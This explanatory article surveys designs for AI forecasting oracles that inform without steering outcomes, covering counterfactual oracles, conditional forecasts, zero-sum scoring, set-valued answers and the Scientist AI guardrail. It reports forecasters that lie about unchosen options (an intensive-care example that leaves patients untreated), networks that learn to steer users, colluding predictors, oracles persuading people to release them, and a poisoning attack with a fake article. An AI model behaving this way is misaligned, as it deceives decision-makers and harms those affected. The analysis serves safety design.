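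Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A separate safety check would use the predictor to estimate the harm from releasing each answer, and withhold answers that seemed too risky. To get past this check and cause a disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing in the training would favour those that do.

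The proof depends on that rarity, which they support with plausibility arguments. They also haven't specified a complete method for preparing the data, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. Their result covers dangers that require many coordinated errors, but one alarming forecast might be enough to start a bank run, and that forecast could be accurate. Preventing the run would then depend on whether the safety check detected that the bank would be in danger only if the forecast were published.

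## How could an AI oracle be designed to inform without steering?

One way to stop an accuracy score from rewarding influence is to score only answers that nobody has read. Other designs score answers that people do read, but change the question or the scoring. Designers have also proposed publishing sets of answers, or having a separate program choose what to publish.

### Counterfactual oracles

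Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*. It answers every question, but a random draw then hides a small share of the answers from everyone. For those questions, an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. For all the others, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a design in which a coin toss decides whether people read the oracle's answer or the oracle is rewarded for it. Because only unread answers are rewarded, the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it can't increase its reward by using the answer to influence the world. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the idea also works for a system that only continues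 a sequence and has no reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the 26 imaginary companies from their toy model, whose profits ran from 0 to 25 without a forecast. A small neural network trained only on the hidden answers learned to predict those with zero error. It still made errors on published forecasts, because publishing an accurate forecast of the undisturbed profit raises that profit by 30%. A company that would have earned 20 gets a forecast of 20 and earns 26. The squared error averaged over all 26 companies works out to about 19, and more training can't reduce it.

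An oracle could predict what would happen if people never learned its answer. Jobst Heitzig's main objection to this design, in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, is that the assumption becomes false once people read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer describes what would have happened had they not read it, rather than what will happen.

This is a serious defect in a profit forecast, but it matters less in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. If an oracle predicts that 300 people would drown in a flood if no forecast were issued, the authorities have a reason to evacuate the valley and save them. But the oracle can't predict how many would drown if the authorities evacuated only half the valley.

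Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If the system hides 1% of flood forecasts, some valleys miss warnings that the oracle had ready. Somebody also has to find out what happened in the hidden cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only inside the system's own model of the world, which avoids these drawbacks. The answers then depend on how well that model describes a world without the forecast.

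The design can also fail if there are several oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that users mustn't ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. Competing AI companies could cause the same problem by accident. Suppose two of them each hide a random 1% of answers, and readers respond to either oracle as they would to a single published forecast. When one oracle's answer is hidden, people nearly always read the other's. For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, both oracles would learn to forecast about 10.4, close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. To prevent this, the two AI companies would have to hide their answers at the same time. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also concludes that the design's safety depends partly on how oracles interact,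 and that the versions we know how to build are less safe than some we don't know how to build.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers think are safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to talk anyone into releasing it, but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If someone asks whether a bank will fail, a "yes" could be enough to start a run on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise asking such an oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same once people have heard it.

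### Conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which no ordinary forecast can be right, as with the regulator and the troubled bank. Officials order social distancing if the published chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always keeps infections low, and they are always high without it. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the infections it predicts, while a forecast of 50% or less leads to many infections.

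Now suppose the forecaster publishes two forecasts, a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. The officials order distancing, there are few infections, and both forecasts are correct. The forecasts affect infections only through the officials' decision, so publishing them doesn't change the chance of many infections under either decision.

Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only what affects what, we can't be sure a correct conditional forecast exists unless the forecast affects the outcome only through the conditions it names. That requirement is hard to meet in a real epidemic, where many people stay at home after reading an alarming forecast, whatever officials do. The number of infections without official distancing then still depends on the forecast. The forecaster could add people's own caution to the conditions, but the list may grow long.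 Boeken and colleagues also mention Covid-19 forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect. This made the forecasts more reliable but left officials less time to use them.

A more serious problem is that an AI can score better by lying about an option that nobody then chooses, as in the example of the doctor and the two treatments. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. An AI that gives a single number and is scored on squared error does best by forecasting exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the hospital to withhold the extra care. Asking for conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't help, because a false one still scores better.

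| Forecast without extra care | Forecast with extra care | Hospital's decision | Patients who die | AI's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 95% | no extra care | 90% | 0.09 |

The hospital never learns that the 95% was wrong.

Economists and computer scientists first studied this problem in *decision markets*, where traders bet on what would happen under each option and the organiser then picks the option that looks best. Bets on the rejected options never pay out. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision-maker advised by a single forecaster always take the best option.

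In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues found that choosing at random some of the time fixes this problem. Suppose the hospital follows the forecast for 95% of patients and does the opposite for the other 5%. It then divides the AI's score for each patient by the probability of the decision made for that patient, so a case from the 5% counts 19 times as much as one from the 95%. On average, the forecasts with and without extra care then carry equal weight whichever one the hospital prefers, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the decision.

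But of every 1,000 such patients, 50 would go without care they needed, causing about 35 extra deaths. The hospital could cut the random share to 0.1%, which would mean less than one extra death per 1,000 patients, though it would then have only one case in 1,000 to test the forecast for patients without extra care. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to choosing a terrible option at random, and may not know the exact probability they would choose it.

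Randomised experiments avoid part of this drawback, because researchers have already assigned people to each option for other reasons. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 862 results from 21 papers released since May 2026. The model's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. That would be less than one point on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, though many effects economists measure are also small. An oracle's developers could use such experiments to check conditional forecasts about job training or cash grants, but not about interest rates, because central banks don't set rates at random.

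Boeken and colleagues suggest changing the score instead. A developer who has several outcomes for the same forecast can estimate how much of the squared error comes from unpredictability and subtract it. If the forecast is f, and a share s of n events happen, the corrected loss is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the earlier example, forecasting 100% scored best although the true chance was then 80%. The corrected loss for that forecast would average 0.04, while the honest forecast of 60% would average zero and score best. The correction solves a problem that no ordinary scoring rule could, but it needs repeated events. It also gives both rows of the hospital table an average of zero, so it removes the reward for the false forecast without discouraging it.

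Another option, from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. The AI would then have a direct reason to recommend extra care. But it would also have a stake in the outcome, which oracle designers were trying to avoid, and someone would have to value every outcome in advance.

### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more AI predictors for conditional forecasts and score them against each other. With two predictors, each one's score is its accuracy minus the other's, so the scores add up to zero. The hospital takes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the option that looks better.

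Suppose both predictors correctly say that 90% of patients die without extra care.

| Predictor A: deaths with extra care | Predictor B: deaths with extra care | Hospital's decision | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | extra care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | extra care | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | no extra care | 0 | 0 |

If both predictors give the false forecast, the outcome becomes easier for both to predict, so neither gains. Either one could raise its score from 0 to 0.56 by switching to the true figure, because the hospital would provide the care and the result would show the other's mistake. A predictor that made the wrong option look good would also score worse, because the hospital would try that option and see the result.

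Hudson proves that with zero-sum scoring, if there are at least two predictors and each does the best it can given the others' forecasts, the decision-maker always picks the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasts for the rejected options can still be wrong, but not by enough to change the decision. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring has this property. Developers are therefore unlikely to get it by accident from ordinary training.

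The method also works for long lists of options. A diner who asks an oracle which restaurant to choose hasn't specified a dish, so the forecast could still influence what they order. Treating each meal as a separate option fixes this but makes the list much longer. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can compare one half of the options with the other, keep the better half and repeat, so 1,000 meals need about ten comparisons.

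Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn how their forecasts affected the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks steered the user towards predictable actions, so their forecasts became more accurate for whichever action the user chose but less accurate across all the actions. The user's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving.

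In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training them on cases they couldn't influence reduced the steering. Zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further, perhaps because one prediction's errors could raise the other's score.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Real models have gaps in their knowledge, and different companies' models often make the same mistakes. If both predictors wrongly believed that extra care was dangerous, neither would gain by predicting otherwise. The last row of the table shows another weakness. Two predictors that preferred the bad outcome for some other reason could mislead the hospital together and score no worse than two honest ones. Training would reward either one for deviating, but only if it sometimes tried a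 different forecast.

### Answers that are sets

None of these designs determines which forecast to publish when several would come true if published. Heitzig argues that people consult an oracle to be influenced by it, so designers should remove the oracle's choice between answers rather than its influence.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would make itself accurate, though the 80% is unstable. The question doesn't specify how to choose among these numbers, so an oracle that picked one would be deciding the company's chances on some other basis.

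Heitzig would have the oracle publish a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain every chance of success that could result from the founder reading it and acting on it, even if the founder takes only part of it seriously. Each value in the set must also be one that some reading would produce, or that readings could come arbitrarily close to producing. If several sets meet these conditions, the oracle must report the smallest, called the *least fixed point*.

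To find it, the oracle first works out what would happen if it refused to answer. In the example, the start-up would have a 40% chance, so 40% goes into the set. The founder might act on that number, so the oracle has to include what happens next.

| Forecast the founder acts on | Resulting chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| none | 40% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 31% | 23% |
| 23% | 17% |
| … | … |
| 10% | 10% |

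If the oracle must give an unbroken range, it gives 10% to 40%. Without that requirement, the smallest set has gaps, containing every value from 10% to about 26% and scattered values up to 40%. Neither set includes 80% or 90%. The start-up begins below the 80% tipping point, so repeated forecasting and correction would never take it to the better outcome.

Heitzig therefore offers a second rule, which reports the smallest set containing the no-forecast result and every single-number forecast that would come true if announced. Here that set is 10% to 90%, which treats the optimistic and pessimistic outcomes alike but tells the founder very little. In Heitzig's model, this vagueness unsettles people and leaves the start-up with about a 41% chance.

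A set of forecasts of this kind always exists, even if people's response changes abruptly. For the regulator who made every public forecast wrong, the set is 5% and 60%, because acting on the 60% forecast makes the risk 5% and acting on the 5% forecast makes it 60%. This answer is correct, but unlike the two conditional forecasts, it doesn't tell the regulator what to do. When a forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary single number.

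The two rules can produce very different forecasts. In the earlier group of similar banks, if no forecast is published, nobody withdraws money and 5% of the banks fail, so the smallest set is just 5%. Publishing that is accurate and does no harm. If depositors were already panicking and 95% of the banks would fail without a forecast, the smallest set could be just 95%, even if a trusted forecast of 5% would have calmed them. The smallest set tends to confirm whatever was going to happen anyway. The second rule would give a range from 5% to 95% in both cases, and frightened depositors might act on the upper end. Heitzig's rules leave the oracle nothing to choose, but the designer still has to choose between the rules, and readers given a range still have to decide which number to act on.

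Computing the set also requires knowing how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. Heitzig would train one network to predict those reactions, score it only on accuracy, and leave the search for the set to a separate program. But only the published answer can be checked against a real outcome, so how to learn people's reactions to the other answers remains an open question.

### The Scientist AI

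The research organisation LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build a system with a similar division of labour. Bengio and colleagues would train a predictor to explain a fixed set of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A separate program, which they call a *scaffold*, would decide what to publish.

The predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. If a million posts say that a bank is failing, the data would record that a million people said so, and the predictor would have to infer whether the claim is true. This makes the oracle somewhat less likely to merely repeat what its users believe.

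The predictor accounts for its own influence by answering hypothetical questions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) phrases them roughly as "what would be the probability of this event if you were to output q?", for different values of q. The answers show how the event's probability depends on the forecast (the response function), without giving the predictor any reason to prefer one q to another. The scaffold can then look for a q that would be accurate if published.

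If several forecasts would each prove accurate once published, the scaffold chooses between them by written criteria that outsiders can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast with the least predicted harm, which is 5% for the group of banks. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer closest to 50%, the scaffold would publish 32%, and about a third of the banks would fail. Ignoring consequences can therefore do more damage than openly favoring fewer failures.

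If no value would come true, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold publish the one with the smallest error. For the regulator, that is just above 20%, which leads to a rescue every time. For the intensive care unit, it is 70%, so the unit withholds the extra care and 90% of the patients die. Because the rule can lead to a good result or a terrible one, the scaffold needs some other protection against harm.

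That protection is the safety check mentioned earlier, which Bengio and colleagues call a *guardrail*. It compares the risk of harm if the scaffold publishes an answer with the risk if it doesn't. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of a run if the oracle's forecast is withheld and a 20% chance if it is published. Publishing raises the odds of a run from 1:49 to 1:4, or about twelvefold. If the limit were tenfold, the scaffold would withhold the forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes averaging such risk estimates over all plausible theories. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one puts the risk at 40% and the other at zero, the guardrail should use 20%.

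An oracle's refusal to answer can also reveal information. If it gives the risk for sound banks but declines to answer about one bank, depositors may conclude that the bank is in trouble. The guardrail would have to predict how people react to a refusal, and might also need to withhold harmless answers so that a refusal reveals less.

This design depends on how well the predictor answers the hypothetical questions, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Data from before the oracle's release contain few examples of people responding to such an oracle. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. These results may be a poor guide to how a whole country's depositors would behave.

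Developers would also have to train a capable predictor from scratch, because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which may have learned human goals along with human language. The safety proof covers only one predictor at a time. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it still holds when several interact, a situation that also causes problems for counterfactual oracles. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

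### Release rules for AI forecasts

Developers could adopt some simpler rules without waiting for a new kind of AI. Most resemble the practices of central banks and statistical agencies.

**Stated assumptions.** Boeken and colleagues cite the UN's climate panel, which publishes a separate temperature forecast for each scenario of future emissions. An AI oracle could similarly state whether its forecast of a bank's failure assumes a rescue. This has few drawbacks besides longer answers, but readers may ignore the condition, as many Australians did with their central bank's guidance about 2024.

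People may also keep following a forecaster after they have good reason to stop. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI repeatedly predicted whether players would take one box or two. The AI followed a fixed policy, but the players didn't know that. Its predictions influenced them even after they had seen it fail repeatedly. When it always predicted two boxes, players changed their behaviour and its accuracy rose. The experiment didn't test written caveats, but a caveat would probably deter people less than seeing repeated mistakes.

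**Ranges.** Heitzig's sets are the most developed proposal for AI, but their drawback is vagueness. He suggests that a guardrail could also use ranges, publishing an answer if even the highest plausible risk of harm was acceptable and otherwise withholding it or referring it to a person. This is more cautious than relying on a single estimate, but more questions would go unanswered or need human review.

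Statistical agencies release market-moving figures to everyone at a set time so that nobody can trade on them early. None of the five designs includes such a rule, and it would be awkward for chatbots, which answer whenever someone asks. A developer could update the oracle's forecast of, say, the cotton price once a month and give everyone the same number until the next update. Users would get stale answers between updates. They would also know that everyone else had the same number, which makes it easier for a forecast to set off a coordinated run.

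Fornasiere and colleagues expect that access to the Scientist AI will need to be restricted, mainly to prevent misuse. They think a public version might be safe if it answered only factual questions and refused questions about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Applied strictly, that refusal would rule out most of the forecasts economists care about, because bank runs, elections and prices all depend on how people behave. A private version that answered questions about behaviour would give its users an advantage over everyone else.

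Hudson's design needs at least two predictors, and their value depends on whether they can catch each other's mistakes. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) added one fake news article to an archive used by eight AI forecasting systems. Even the system that was hardest to mislead, in which ten agents each ran their own searches, was misled 53% of the time on one measure and 36% on another. Ten forecasters with the same sources can share a false belief as easily as one can hold it. Independence would require separate evidence and probably separately developed models, so it could cost nearly as much as building several oracles.
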